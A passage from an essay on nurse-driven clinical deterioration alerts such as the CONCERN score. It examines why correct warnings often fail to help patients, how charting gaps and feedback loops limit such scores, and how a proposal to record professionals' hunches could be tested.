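A correct warning helps a patient only if someone sees it, learns something from it and changes the treatment, and the new treatment works. If each of these four steps happens 70% of the time, warnings help 24% of the patients they correctly identify (0.7⁴). If they identify only 28% of the patients who will deteriorate, as Wan and colleagues' combined model did, they help about 7% of all patients who will deteriorate.

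Yin and colleagues describe how each step can fail. Staff may not read a display they have to open, and they learn to ignore alarms when there are too many. It may be unclear who should respond. The warning may also arrive after staff have recognised the problem, in which case even a perfect prediction makes no difference.

CONCERN seems especially open to this last objection. Rossetti and colleagues write that the nurse "is already aware that the patient is at risk", so she learns nothing new from the score. But she often needs a doctor to order tests or a transfer, and the doctor may be on another ward and not have read her notes. If the score helps, it probably does so by alerting the people who can act to what the nurse already suspects. This would explain how a system could save lives without discovering anything new to everyone in the hospital. It would also explain why more accurate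 prediction might not help on a ward where doctors and nurses already talk often.

Rossetti and colleagues point out that successful warnings can also make a system look less accurate than it is. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would die without extra treatment. If the staff do nothing, 20% of the alarms turn out to be right. If they act and save eight of the 20, only 12% appear right, because the eight rescued patients count as false alarms. The same problem arose with the English children whose doctors gave them antibiotics after a gut feeling.

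### An alarm that a nurse has to raise first

CONCERN produces a number that is meant to rise and fall with a nurse's unease. This resembles the second sense of "reproducing" the feeling, producing the same signal, except that CONCERN gets the signal from the nurse. The model trained on radiologists' first impressions could predict how alarming they would find a new mammogram without any input from them. CONCERN measures nurses' alarm, or some of its effects, so if nobody checks on a patient, it has nothing comparable to the mammogram from which to predict that a nurse would have been worried. Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions" in nurses' entries.

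CONCERN measures nurses' worry indirectly, through patterns in their behavior. In a test with simulated patients, nurses and doctors said that these patterns matched how nurses behave. But the researchers checked the score against what later happened to patients, not against nurses' ratings of their own worry. They also acknowledge that they can't always tell an expert's actions from a beginner's. For example, an anxious new nurse and an experienced one who has noticed something subtle may both check a patient every hour.

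Dreyfus's argument about bodies and situations still holds here, because CONCERN depends on what nurses notice and can miss whatever they miss. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review from February 2026, cites a study of 49 unplanned transfers to intensive care that linked 46% of them to insufficient monitoring by nurses. On wards where each nurse has many patients, CONCERN has the least information about the patients nobody has had time to look at closely.

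Other records of concern have similar gaps. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, from July 2026, used the messages that staff send one another about patients. Of 5,114 hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated, 12.6% had no message about the patient in the 24 hours before, and 53.8% had no new message in the last six hours. The missing messages don't show whether a worried nurse spoke to a doctor in person or nobody was worried.

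Late record-keeping is another weakness. Nurses sometimes enter several hours of observations together, often because they have been busy with a patient who needs them. Software can detect these late entries afterwards, but it could not have used them at the time. Devices that send readings straight to the record are also a problem, because an automatic reading every few minutes doesn't show whether anyone was worried. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to respond by adding more comments to the automatic readings, and plan to adapt the model.

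The score could also affect the behaviour from which it is calculated. If nurses come to trust it, they may visit a green patient less often and so make fewer entries, which helps keep the patient green. A red patient may get extra checks because of the colour, and these can keep the score red after the original reason for worry has passed. In both cases the score would increasingly reflect its own earlier values. This effect can't have outweighed the benefits in the trial, which found fewer deaths, but the trial lasted about a year, and nurses may take longer than that to start relying on a score.

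### Proposals to record experts' hunches

*Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) proposes collecting traces of unease from many more professions. Its examples include a design director who feels that a project is losing coherence and a film director who senses that a performance has lost its flow. The systems would store possible signs of such feelings over months or years, including hesitations, revisions, changes of tone and experts' own notes. Software would look for signs that recur or grow stronger and suggest what they might mean. Experts would then confirm, reject or reword each suggestion, and the system would adjust.

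Following signs over time is sensible because a single hesitation is hard to interpret, but a manager who hesitates at every meeting about the same supplier may have noticed something. A dated record would also preserve the hunches that turned out to be wrong, which would help correct for selective memory like that of the Dutch doctor who remembered being right about a heart attack. But the paper is a proposal with no data, and Yuan does not claim that AI systems can already do this reliably.

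Checking whether the signals are real would be harder than it was for CONCERN. Rossetti and colleagues could compare their score with deaths and cardiac arrests, but a project that "loses coherence" has no such clear outcome. One of Yuan's suggested tests is whether the signals match patterns that experts recognise, which would show agreement with the experts but not that the experts were right. Kahneman was certain about his officer candidates even though his forecasts were poor, and a system that reproduced his judgments would have passed this test. A better test would record each hunch with a specific prediction and a date, then count how many predictions came true, including those of people who felt no unease.

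Yuan also warns that such systems could treat noise as meaningful, make professionals dependent on them, and let employers monitor what their staff think and feel. Monitoring could harm staff and also make the data less reliable. If a hospital judged nurses by how often they charted, nurses would have a reason to make entries about patients who did not worry them, and the number of entries would be much less useful to doctors for identifying the patients who did.
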